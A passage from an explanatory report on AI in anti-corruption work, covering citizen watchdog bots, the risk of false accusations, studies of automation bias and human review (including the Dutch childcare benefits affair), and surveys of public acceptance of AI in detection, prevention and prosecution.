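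The 1,331 participants chose between messages that varied in six features: the type of injustice, its severity, expressions of anger, political partisanship, gender, and cues that action can succeed. *Designing algorithms against corruption* reports that severe cases increased people's intention to act collectively against corruption. The researchers found no evidence that participants favoured their own political side or gender. Some commonly used features had contrasting effects on different audiences, so wording that motivates one group might put off another.

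The absence of favouritism is encouraging, because a watchdog loses much of its value if people care only about corruption on the other side. But the experiment may have missed an effect, and people may be more partisan when the accused is a politician they know. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actions, and a participant can choose the more rousing of two messages without planning to act on either.

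If serious accusations mobilise more people, as the result for severity suggests, bot operators who want attention will tend to post the most serious ones they can find. These are also the accusations that do the most harm when they are false.

Some evidence suggests that bots can get people to reply. Köbis and colleagues describe Botivist, a project whose bot asked Twitter users who had written about corruption and impunity to suggest solutions and work together. The response rate was 45%. But these users already cared about the subject, and replying takes much less effort than filing a complaint or attending a protest. Chagas (2026) examined about 130,000 tweets mentioning or reacting to 14 Brazilian civic bots to test the hypothesis that such projects have built specialised audiences. A specialised audience may be good at examining receipts, but a politician might worry less about losing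 its votes than about a story on the evening news.

The strongest reason for doubt is a field experiment in Brazil by Freire, Galdino and Mignozzetti (2020). It examined Tá de Pé, a mobile app that let citizens monitor school construction. Aizupiete and Jekabsone report that the app had a negligible effect on public services. The experiment tested the basic assumption that public services improve when citizens can monitor them and complain. It does not show whether a bot like Rosie works, because Tá de Pé's developers do not consider the app AI.

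Better AI might help if citizens' monitoring fails because people overlook problems or find them too hard to report. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask for the important details of a case, and that software could send volunteers personal messages to keep them involved. But if the mayor reads the complaints and does nothing, finding more problems will only produce more unanswered complaints. Brazil's random government audits, by contrast, reduced later corruption, and the officials they exposed risked legal action.

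Odilla and Veloso reach a similar conclusion from their case studies. Activists could inspect spending and report abuses, but were disappointed when no inquiries or sanctions followed. By naming politicians, they tried to impose a punishment that the state had not. This may work against a member of Congress who wants to be re-elected, but an obscure official who awards school contracts has much less to fear from being named on Twitter.

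Many projects also disappear before anyone can tell whether they work. In Nigeria, truckers and small traders used their phones to report traffic checkpoints where officials had extorted bribes from them, but the project's website has since gone offline. Odilla and Veloso write that corruption-reporting tools often get attention at launch and then go dormant.

The conditions that make government tools dangerous can also weaken citizens' tools. Köbis and colleagues note that bottom-up projects do best in countries with free media and free expression, and that people need internet access and technical skills to take part. A government that uses anti-corruption software against its opponents is also likely to withhold spending data and intimidate reporters. Citizens' tools are therefore promising in countries with open records and slow prosecutors, but a much less reliable way out of a corruption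 trap in countries with neither open records nor a free press.

### Accusations that nobody checks first

A citizens' tool has the most power and the fewest safeguards when it publishes automatically. Aizupiete and Jekabsone point out that bottom-up projects lack checks and balances and may publish premature or wrong information. Suppose a bot flags 3,000 expenses in three months, as Rosie did, and is right about 95% of them. If it posts them all, it will wrongly cast suspicion on 150 claims. A misplaced decimal point could turn 1.2 kg of food into 12 kg, and the politician would have to defend a legitimate claim.

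A human check can greatly reduce how many of Rosie's flags lead to a report. The team reported 629 reimbursements to the lower house after the bot had flagged over 3,000 expenses, or roughly one for every five flags. The other claims were not necessarily honest, since the volunteers may have run out of time or chosen the clearest cases. But people chose which cases to report, while the bot's automatic posts went out without that selection.

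This risk is probably easiest to defend for members of Congress. They chose public office, their receipts are already public, and they can answer an accusation before a large audience. None of this applies to a junior clerk or a small contractor. A group that moves from politicians' expenses to procurement should therefore require stronger proof, even if the software is equally accurate.

One common reply is that bots should publish data rather than verdicts. A bot can post the receipt, mark the line that lists wine and link to the rule against claiming for alcohol, without calling the politician corrupt. Readers can then check the evidence themselves. This approach also fits the finding on severity, because a group can describe a serious case in neutral language. But a bot that posts only suspicious expense claims implies guilt however carefully it words its posts, so the approach reduces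 the harm of a false positive without removing it.

Verifying cases before posting them offers better protection. If each check took 20 minutes, 3,000 flags would require 1,000 hours of work, or about three weeks for a team of eight. OPS volunteers already do roughly this, using its bot's findings as a starting point for their own audits. Its organisers chose not to rely mostly on machines because they consider human action essential to fighting corruption from below.

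Human review is also less risky for a citizens' project than for a government in a corruption trap. The reason for removing people from a government's system was that a corrupt official could bury a case, whereas a corrupt volunteer can bury it only within her own group. If the data and code are open, another group can find the same receipt and publish it, so a suspect would have to bribe or frighten every group. The main argument for letting software act alone is therefore weakest for citizens' tools, which publish accusations most readily.

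Groups can also give people a right of reply. They might send a politician the receipt a week before posting it, publish her answer alongside the claim, and attach any later correction to the original post. A week's delay does little harm if she has already spent the money, but it could make a warning about a tender that closes tomorrow useless. In that case, a group might publish the red flag immediately without naming any individual.

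Advance notice gives a powerful suspect time to threaten the group, and activists already face lawsuits, online abuse and attempts to discredit them, according to Odilla and Veloso. A small group with no lawyer may withdraw a true accusation because it cannot afford to defend it. Careful verification helps here too, since a group that has kept the receipt and a record of its checks is in a better position if someone sues.

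### How few studies compare the two models

Researchers have barely tested whether citizens' tools work better than governments'. Aizupiete and Jekabsone searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 479 works on AI and corruption since 2000. Only three also mentioned "top-down" or "bottom-up", and a second database added two more. With synonyms such as "centralized" and "grassroots", they found 11 articles on top-down approaches and 18 on bottom-up ones, but these articles do not necessarily compare the two approaches.

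Aizupiete and Jekabsone's comparison takes many of its entries from Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021), so it is not independent support for the view that the operator matters most. Its categories can also be unclear. They classify Digiwhist, a procurement transparency project by six European universities, as top-down, although universities are not government agencies and journalists can use the project's public website. Academics may build a tool, a government may supply its data and citizens may use it, and each group can influence what the tool finds and who hears about it.

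A direct test would keep the software the same and change only what happens to its findings. Researchers could take several hundred tenders with high risk scores and randomly send some to an audit office, publish some through a citizens' group, and do both with the rest. They could then compare how many tenders the authorities corrected, what the contracts cost and how many honest firms suffered from a mistaken flag. Keeping the groups separate would be hard, because an auditor who reads about one suspicious tender in the newspaper may look more closely at the others.

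## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Every proposal to give a person the final decision depends on that person noticing when the software is wrong. This applies both to a volunteer who checks a receipt before a bot posts it and to a prosecutor who signs a charge. The evidence about corruption cases is indirect, because the experiments concern hiring, lending, teaching and data entry, and the best-documented failure was in welfare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the evidence also comes from artificial checking tasks.

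### What a reviewer has to add

With the looser threshold, the audit office described earlier had 650 flags, 490 of them false. Suppose each flag concerns one supplier, and the office pursues every supplier whose flag its reviewers accept. Reviewers who catch 30% of the false flags clear 147 honest suppliers and leave 343 wrongly pursued, while reviewers who catch 80% clear 392 and leave 98.

A reviewer could match either figure by dismissing flags at random, without reading any files. The table compares reviewers who dismiss flags at random with reviewers who weigh the evidence and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the 160 true flags.

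| Review | Honest suppliers pursued | Corrupt suppliers pursued | Share of those pursued who are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 160 | 25% |
| Catches 30% of false flags | 343 | 144 | 30% |
| Dismisses 30% of all flags at random | 343 | 112 | 25% |
| Catches 80% of false flags | 98 | 144 | 60% |
| Dismisses 80% of all flags at random | 98 | 32 | 25% |

An agency that reports only how many flags its staff reject therefore does not show whether their review helps. Even the better reviewers fall well short of the 95% certainty that the earlier example required for a criminal charge. To reach it with 144 true cases, they could let through at most seven false ones, so they would have to catch nearly 99% of the false flags.

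### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. An auditor who has seen a high score for the road contract may read the file looking for confirmation and pass over a letter from a rival firm explaining that it was too busy to bid. The EU's AI Act names this bias in its rules on human oversight.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes. They asked 2,784 people who do small paid tasks online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves and planted the errors.

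Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt number, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% when the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the problem. If reviewers checked the 490 false flags, 88 people would still be wrongly pursued at the highest of these rates and 338 at the lowest. Crowdworkers are not auditors, so the exact rates mean little for procurement, but the gap between them matters more. A reviewer can easily see that software has misread a price, but she needs to know the market to judge whether a single bid has an innocent explanation, and most false flags will probably require that kind of knowledge.

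Lack of expertise also led people to reject correct answers. One suggestion in the experiment was correct, but only someone who knew two ways of counting emissions from electricity could tell. Only 21% of participants accepted it. A reviewer who doesn't understand procurement could likewise dismiss a correct flag.

Experts may be better at correcting the machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, which in some cases was judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and a few other studies with this set-up found only weak evidence of it. These studies are few, but they suggest that a trained auditor with her own caseload is likely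 to be more careful than the typical participant.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The report's evidence includes the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so the two are not independent sources.

### Selective adherence

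Reviewers can also follow advice when it fits a prejudice and question it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both biases in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using predictions of their performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants read that the predictions came from an algorithm, and others read that they came from a human expert.

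Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This test differs from the one Beck and colleagues ran because people who trust both sources too much would pass it. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of the prediction's source. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants shortly after the Dutch benefits scandal. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

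*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

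The professionals followed the fair model and the generic model equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model it became a bias against women, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. Neither the warning nor the explanation was enough to make people correct the model.

Yet participants often went against the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer who often overrules a model can evidently still pass on some of its bias, so a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence that review works. In the Commission's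 own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic model more when it matched their own preferences. This conclusion is less certain, because in their results personal preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it. Given this and the results from civil servants in the Dutch experiment, selective adherence is a plausible risk among professionals but not an established habit.

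The risk that reviewers miss a model's errors is probably greatest when both have learned from the same history. Auditors are unlikely to question a high score that matches their office's old suspicions, so review fails in the cases where it is most needed.

### Too little time and too much to lose

Suppose a proper check of a flagged contract takes two working days. Checking all 650 would take 1,300 days, but two auditors who each work 220 days a year can check only 220 contracts in that year. They would have to leave the other 430 unread or spend less time on each contract.

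More time may not help much if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, slower participants were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

A reviewer also has a personal reason to accept flags. If she dismisses one and a newspaper later uncovers a kickback, she will look careless or bribed. She can defend accepting a false flag by pointing to the score, and the supplier bears most of the harm. The rule used earlier to set thresholds for audits and charges also applies to her own interests. If blame for a missed case would hurt her ten times as much as blame for a mistaken accusation, her safest choice is to accept any flag with more than a 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%, chance of being right. An average flag on the list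 has a 25% chance, so she would accept it without opening the file.

Auditors face the opposite pressure when a flag concerns someone powerful. Accepting a flag against the minister's brother may risk an auditor's career, however strong the evidence. Interviews with 13 of the participants in the Joint Research Centre's study suggest that loyalty to an employer is common. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

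### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any surplus later. In 2013, its tax authorities began using a risk classification model to flag applications more likely to be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what followed, relying largely on investigations by the Dutch parliament and the data protection authority.

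Civil servants manually reviewed the applications with high scores, but payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family, before anyone had reviewed the case. Families with little money had to live without the benefit while they waited. For the suspension, the human was therefore at best on the loop, though an official could have pointed to the manual review and said that a human was in the loop.

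The reviewers could ask parents for more evidence and label them as fraudsters, however minor the error. The authorities could reclaim all the benefits already paid and stop future ones because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The rules left little or no room to adapt the penalty to a family's situation. A reviewer might therefore correctly find an error in a file the model had flagged and still take part in an injustice.

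The authorities applied the most damaging label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without reviewing cases individually. They added it by default if a parent labelled as a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. The authorities used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

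The tax authorities also had to show that the new methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost. This gave them a reason to accept flags whether or not the accusations were accurate. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so reviewers lost the easiest way to discover a mistake.

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and people with an immigrant background or low income were disproportionately affected. Some of this harm came from the harsh law and from stricter enforcement that began before 2013, rather than from the model. The affair shows that review offers little protection if it comes after the punishment, if the reviewer cannot choose a milder response, or if her agency needs the money. However, it concerned welfare rather than corruption, and it doesn't show what share of the model's mistakes the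 reviewers caught.

### Reviewers who protect the guilty

The failures described so far mostly leave honest people under suspicion. Corrupt reviewers can also deliberately suppress true flags, for money or to protect an ally. None of the experiments above included a bribed or partisan reviewer, so there is no measured rate of such suppression.

Ordinary performance figures can hide favoritism by reviewers. Suppose 20 of the 160 true flags concern firms that finance the governing party. A reviewer who catches 80% of false flags, dismisses those 20 true ones and accepts the other 140 has kept 87.5% of the true flags. A colleague who catches as many false flags but loses 20 true ones at random has the same record, even though only the first reviewer has protected all of the governing party's flagged donors.

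The reviewer's motives are hard to judge from outside as well. An auditor who dismisses flags against her own party may have taken a bribe, may fear her director, or may believe her party is honest. The last is selective adherence, which training might reduce, though it would do nothing about a bribe. To catch all three, an agency has to look for patterns in decisions rather than evidence of intent.

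### Designs meant to make review real

Requiring a written reason to dismiss a flag, but only one click to accept it, encourages reviewers to accept. Beck and colleagues found evidence of this effect when they asked half their participants only to mark wrong suggestions as wrong, and the other half to type in the right value as well. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more errors. It also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so its overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the first group. In anti-corruption work, the extra step could therefore leave more honest suppliers under suspicion even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

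Requiring reasons for both accepting and dismissing a flag should remove this imbalance. Reviewers who accept a flag could be required to name evidence that the score does not already include, such as a payment or a family link. At ten minutes each, reasons for 650 flags would take about 108 hours, or nearly three weeks of one person's time, which is a small burden compared with 343 mistaken cases. But the evidence for this design is indirect, because typing a number is different from writing a reason, and the experiment had no group for whom accepting and dismissing took equal work. Reviewers might also learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

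A random second review is aimed more at dishonesty. Suppose an outside office re-examines 10% of dismissals, chosen by lottery after the first reviewer has decided. If she has deliberately dismissed 20 true flags, the chance that none of them is re-examined is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If she has dismissed only one, the chance is 90%. A bribe for a single huge contract could still be worth the risk, so an agency should probably re-examine every dismissal involving a contract above a certain value. None of the experiments tested whether the threat of a second review deters anyone.

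The second reviewer should also start without seeing the score or the first decision. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between several people can overstate the quality of their work when they all saw the same machine suggestion. Two auditors who both trust the score may agree and still be wrong. A second review also doesn't help in a corruption trap if both reviewers answer to the same minister.

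Logging dismissals lets others check them for patterns. If an auditor dismissed 18 of 20 flags against party donors but only 40 of 100 other flags, an outside body should reread the 18 files. The difference might have an innocent cause, such as a model that scores donors inaccurately, so it justifies an inquiry but not an accusation. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides to find bias and improve the software, but they did not test this.

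Logging only dismissals makes it riskier for reviewers to dismiss a flag but no riskier to accept one, which adds to the pressure that already leads honest auditors to accept weak flags. The log should also record acceptances and what investigators eventually found. This would give reviewers the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked.

Seeded test cases are files with known answers that an agency mixes in with real ones. Beck and colleagues used much the same method in their experiment, which let them measure that people caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. So there is good evidence that seeded cases can measure how well people review, but not that they improve it. An audit office could use old contracts that auditors have already examined in depth. If the tests included 40 honest contracts with false flags, a reviewer who catches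 30% of false flags would usually score between about 16% and 44%, far below one who catches 80%. The office would have to withdraw each test before anyone contacted the supplier.

Seeded cases can detect carelessness and ignorance, but a corrupt reviewer can pass every test because nobody bribes her to bury a five-year-old file. An agency worried about bribery also needs the lottery and the log.

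Simpler measures have had disappointing results. The warning about discrimination did not make professionals follow the generic model less than the fair one. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it had no consistent effect, though the amount may have been too small to matter. People who were sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes in the same experiment, which is a reason to choose them as reviewers, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. In an audit office, some of those would be true flags.

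Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that people do not reliably protect the public from harmful algorithms, and that rules requiring their oversight therefore give agencies cover to adopt flawed systems and avoid blame. The later study by Gaudeul and colleagues supports the first claim for discrimination, but the better results with experts suggest that it does not hold for every kind of error. The second claim is strongest where nobody measures what reviewers catch. An agency could answer it by publishing results from seeded cases before it relies on its staff to correct the software. If staff catch only 30% of false flags, the agency should use the scores only for steps where it can tolerate 343 mistakes, such as opening a file.

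## What citizens accept for each anti-corruption task

Citizens may want a person to approve every accusation, even if that person misses many of the AI's mistakes. But no published survey appears to have asked people directly how much authority AI should have in detecting, preventing or prosecuting corruption. Köbis and Starke set out the categories for such a survey in 2020, but their abstract contains no survey data. The bot experiment in *Designing algorithms against corruption* varied only the bot's messages, not its authority.

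The closest evidence comes from a Romanian opinion survey, German research on fraud detection, a British experiment on permits, and experiments on AI judges. Only the Romanian survey covered corruption, and it was the least specific about decision authority.

### A Romanian survey on AI and corruption

In May and June 2025, two Romanian firms, RoCoach and Novel Research, surveyed 800 people online. According to The Diplomat Bucharest's *Nearly three quarters of Romanians believe that AI can help reduce corruption*, 72% believed that AI could help reduce corruption and make public institutions more transparent. The survey found that 44.5% thought this would also require structural reforms and controls, and that nearly 27% supported AI in public administration if people kept the final decisions. All the respondents were employed urban internet users aged 18 to 64, so the survey left out pensioners,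 the unemployed and rural residents.

The other 73% do not necessarily reject human control. The Diplomat Bucharest does not give the exact questions, but the 44.5% and the 27% add up to almost exactly 72%, so they may be two answers to one question that allowed a single choice. In that case, many of those who picked reforms may also want an official to decide. If respondents could choose several answers, those who skipped the one about human decisions may have thought it too obvious to mention.

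However, 73% of respondents in the same survey demanded clear human oversight and accountability mechanisms. This is a separate result from the 27% figure, and the two add up to 100% only by coincidence.

Wanting oversight is different from wanting a person to make the final decision, because a system with a human on the loop also has oversight. Most of these Romanians evidently want AI under some kind of human control, but the survey does not show whether they want that control before or after the machine acts.

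The results of two broader surveys don't concern corruption either. BCG's *Citizens Around the World Are Ready for AI-Powered Public Services* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents across 44 countries wanted human oversight of public services that use AI, particularly for complex or consequential decisions. TechRadar's *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* describes a British survey for the software firm Pega, in which 47% of more than 2,000 adults wanted staff to keep the final decision in areas such as benefits and mental health support. Both companies do business in this field.

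Support for full automation can look much higher when a question doesn't specify a task. In May 2026, the Russian job site SuperJob published a poll of 1,600 economically active people, 55% of whom liked the idea of replacing officials and members of parliament with AI. Yuga.ru's *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить чиновников искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that supporters said AI does not take bribes or get tired, while opponents asked who would go to prison for its fatal mistakes. A respondent who imagined quicker passport renewals and one who imagined automatic prosecutions could both have said yes. Respondents also may not have taken the idea very seriously, since the same article mentions a poll by another organisation in which only 4% of Russians thought such a replacement was realistic.

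### Catching fraudsters and deciding on benefits

Respondents to a German survey seem to draw a clear line between AI finding cases and AI deciding them. The polling institute forsa questioned 1,016 adults online for SAS, a software company. Kommune21's *Begrenztes Vertrauen in KI* (1 July 2024) reports that 67% welcomed AI that helps catch fraudsters, but 65% were sceptical about AI deciding on state support.

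SAS used the announcement to promote its own AI platform as trustworthy, so it could gain from both findings, the public unease about AI and the support for fraud detection. A company that pays for a survey can usually influence the questions and choose which results to publicise, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The larger problem is that the two questions differ in both AI's role and the people affected. In one, AI helps to find people described as fraudsters, while in the other it decides about people who need money from the state. The table shows which combinations of role and people are missing from the published results.

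| | AI helps to find cases | AI decides what happens |
|---|---|---|
| People described as fraudsters | 67% in favour | Not reported |
| People who need state support | Not reported | 65% sceptical |

The survey fits two explanations that have opposite implications for anti-corruption work. Respondents may object to AI deciding anything important, in which case they would also oppose automatic penalties for fraudsters, and a government should leave charges to prosecutors. Or they may mainly want to protect people who depend on benefits, and might be happy for software to punish a minister who took kickbacks.

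To separate the effect of the task from that of the accused person's power, researchers could describe the same offence, such as claiming €5,000 for work that nobody did, and randomly attribute it to a minister, a junior clerk, a contractor or a benefit claimant. They would also randomize whether AI found the case, published it or imposed the penalty. If support fell equally for all four people when AI imposed the penalty, the task would explain the drop. If it fell only for the clerk and the claimant, the person's power would matter too.

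The word "fraudsters" also makes the question easy to answer, because it implies that the people the software finds are guilty. Someone who likes the idea of catching fraudsters might feel differently about a list like the one in the earlier audit example, which had three honest suppliers for every corrupt one, even if an auditor checks them all.

### Supervision of software that looks for tax fraud

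The most detailed evidence on detection also comes from Germany. In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked people to rate systems for finding tax fraud. Their final sample was 1,099 members of an online panel, surveyed in March 2021. Each person saw eight cards, each showing which of seven features a system had, and rated every system from 1 to 7.

One feature, "no human supervision", meant that the automated system alone was responsible for identifying suspicious cases, and it raised the average rating by 0.32 points. The other six features had larger effects. The rating rose by 0.80 points if the tax authority took full responsibility for any damage from false accusations, by 0.66 each for non-discrimination, protection against hackers and limits on the use of data, by 0.64 for near-perfect accuracy, and by 0.57 if the system explained to people why it had flagged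 them.

Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people may see a machine as less biased in looking for tax fraud when no human supervises it. If so, the German public would accept more machine autonomy in detection than most human-in-the-loop proposals allow.

But the cards may have confused people. The researchers presented all seven features as ethical principles that a system could satisfy, so an unsupervised system got a green tick and a supervised one got a red cross. A respondent in a hurry could easily take the tick as a good sign. The paper also uses two names for this feature, "machine autonomy" and "limited machine autonomy", which have nearly opposite meanings.

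The positive average also depends heavily on one card. The researchers sorted respondents into five groups, and the largest, with 31% of the sample, gave this card an average rating of 6.34 and each of the other seven an average of 2.28 or less. It was almost certainly the card with seven ticks, since the researchers say this group liked systems that satisfied every principle and gave low ratings to the rest.

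The group's favourite card was 4.27 points above its average of 2.07 for the other seven. In a balanced design, each feature has a tick on four of the eight cards, and the researchers' method compares those four with the other four. Because the favourite had no crosses, it adds 4.27 / 4, or about 1.07 points, to the group's estimated effect for every feature. The group makes up 31% of the sample, so the card adds 0.33 points to each average effect across the sample, which is roughly the whole average effect of having no supervision. These people may have wanted software to work alone, or they may just have liked a card without any crosses.

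The clearest result is that 14% of respondents wanted human supervision, the only feature that strongly affected their ratings. They tended to be older and less educated, and they trusted AI less than some other groups did. Another 24% hardly cared about any feature. Most Germans in the sample seem not to have considered supervision essential for finding suspicious tax cases, but the results do not show that they wanted to get rid of it.

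The high value people placed on the tax authority's responsibility may be more useful to an anti-corruption agency. An agency could let software list suspicious contracts and promise to compensate any supplier it wrongly accuses. The results suggest that this promise might win more support than having an official approve each flag, though tax fraud is not corruption and nobody in the survey had to choose directly between compensation and an official's approval.

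### Permits and preventive decisions

Many preventive decisions resemble decisions about permits. A contracting authority checks whether a firm meets the rules before letting the firm bid, just as a council checks whether a resident qualifies for a parking space. Both usually involve applying a rule to documents, and neither involves accusing anyone of a crime.

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2019 survey of 2,143 people in Britain about AI in permit decisions. Respondents repeatedly chose between two systems for granting permits, first for work visas and then for residents' parking. The parking permits depended on location for half the respondents, which left officials little discretion, and on need for the other half, which left officials a lot.

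The researchers randomly varied how much of the decision the algorithm made, its accuracy, its cost, the chance to appeal and several other features. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these features changed the probability that people chose a system.

| Change | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision 75%, not zero | +4 | +3 | +1 |
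| Algorithm 99% accurate, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost £100 per application, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost £1,000 per application, not £10 | −20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

A larger human share made visa systems slightly more popular, but the evidence for an effect on parking permits was weak. For parking permits that depended on need, people preferred to limit the human share to 25%. Accuracy and cost mattered much more than the human share in all three cases.

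These comparisons depend partly on the values the researchers chose. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% removes 19 of every 20 mistakes, and £1,000 is a hundred times £10. But even a smaller improvement, from 80% to 90%, raised support for a visa system by 8 points, twice the effect of the largest human share.

Every system that respondents read about had an administrator who "processes the application", even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so the results are limited evidence about removing people altogether. It is also hard to picture what it means to make 75% of a decision. An official who makes most of a decision may do more than a human in the loop is required to do. The small effects might have been larger if the choice had been between an official who must approve each visa and software that issues visas alone.

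The chance to appeal was at least twice as important as the human share in each case. This suggests that citizens might accept automatic preventive steps if the people affected could get them reversed. In the road contract example, software could freeze the award, and the winning bidder could ask for a hearing within ten days. An appeal differs from having a human on the loop because the bidder can start it herself, without waiting for an official to notice a mistake.

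Horvath and colleagues also tested whether human involvement would make people more forgiving of a system's faults, and found little evidence that it did. When officials had little discretion, people were somewhat more willing to accept expensive parking permits if humans had a large share in the decision. But there was no consistent pattern, and human involvement did not make up for poor accuracy. If a procurement agency's model makes many mistakes, adding an official's signature probably won't make it acceptable.

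Respondents who preferred dealing with officials to using an app cared more than average about the human role. Among them, 47% chose a visa system when it had no human share, and 54% did when the human share was 75%. Suppliers who rarely use digital services may likewise object more to an automated bidding system, though the experiment did not include businesses.

Permit applicants want something from the state, whereas an anti-corruption tool may flag a bidder for a suspected crime. The results apply best to routine checks, such as whether a company has paid its taxes. They apply less well to freezing an award when software flags possible collusion, since people who read about the freeze in the news may treat it as an accusation.

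### AI judges

Researchers have studied punishment mainly by asking people about AI judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret.

Chen and colleagues found that people gave human judges the advantage more because they believed a human would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly than because they doubted that a machine could understand the parties or let them speak. Public opposition to AI judges might therefore weaken if the software proved accurate. Supporters of the stricter position on punishment described earlier can still argue that the accused deserves a human judge, but they should not assume that most people oppose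 AI judges for that reason.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), by Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, reports similar results from two experiments with 1,822 participants. People recognised that an algorithm could be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. They trusted algorithms even less in emotionally complex cases than in simple or technically difficult ones. Among corruption cases, a trial about forged tender documents may seem technical to most people, while the trial of a nurse who took bribes to pay for her son's treatment is more emotional.

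Neither study concerned corruption, and both sets of experiments predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so attitudes may have changed since. Participants may also have imagined themselves as parties to the case, whereas someone thinking about a corrupt minister is more likely to see herself as a taxpayer whose money he stole, and may worry less about whether he gets a fair hearing. As in the forsa survey, the answers may reflect who is being judged as much as what the machine does.

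These experiments also provide little evidence about charging, because a judge hears the defence before punishing anyone, while a prosecutor usually does not have to hear it before bringing charges. People might accept automatic charges more readily because a court can still acquit the accused, or less readily because a charge does harm before any trial.

### The line for each task

The table gives a best estimate of where most citizens would draw the line for each step. "Moderate" confidence means studies of a similar use of AI give fairly consistent support, and "low" means the estimate depends on a much looser comparison. High confidence in any of the estimates would require a survey about corruption itself.

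| Task | Step | Probably acceptable to most people | Confidence | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Listing suspicious contracts | Software makes the list without approval of each flag | Moderate | Tax fraud and forsa surveys |
| Detection | Opening an audit | Software opens it and an auditor can call it off | Low | Tax fraud survey |
| Detection | Publishing a named suspect | No estimate | None | None |
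| Prevention | Checking whether a bidder meets the rules | Software checks, with a right of appeal | Moderate | Permit experiment |
| Prevention | Freezing an award | Software freezes it briefly, with a quick appeal to a person | Low | Permit experiment |
| Prosecution | Charging | A prosecutor decides | Low | AI judge experiments |
| Prosecution | Judging guilt and sentencing | A human judge decides | Moderate | AI judge experiments |

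Citizens' preferences about supervising AI in detection are fairly weak. Most people in the tax survey did not insist on supervision, but the forsa question described AI as helping, so respondents could have assumed that an official would do the rest. An agency that lets software list contracts without approval would probably face little public resistance, as long as auditors investigate before anyone is penalized. However, the 14% who strongly wanted supervision are enough to cause trouble after a scandal.

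Freezing an award is harder to classify because it can both prevent a loss and punish a bidder. A small construction firm that has already hired workers for the road contract may tolerate a ten-day delay but could be ruined by a six-month one. People who accept an automatic parking decision that they can appeal may not accept an automatic freeze that lasts until the appeal is over. A survey would have to state the length of the freeze, or respondents would imagine very different delays.

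No comparable study covers publication. People appear to accept automatic detection, but that acceptance may not extend to publication, because they may be thinking of a list on an auditor's desk rather than a post that thousands of strangers can read. Although a bot that posts a suspicious receipt has not charged anyone, the politician it names gets no trial at which to clear her name.

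## How acceptance differs between sectors

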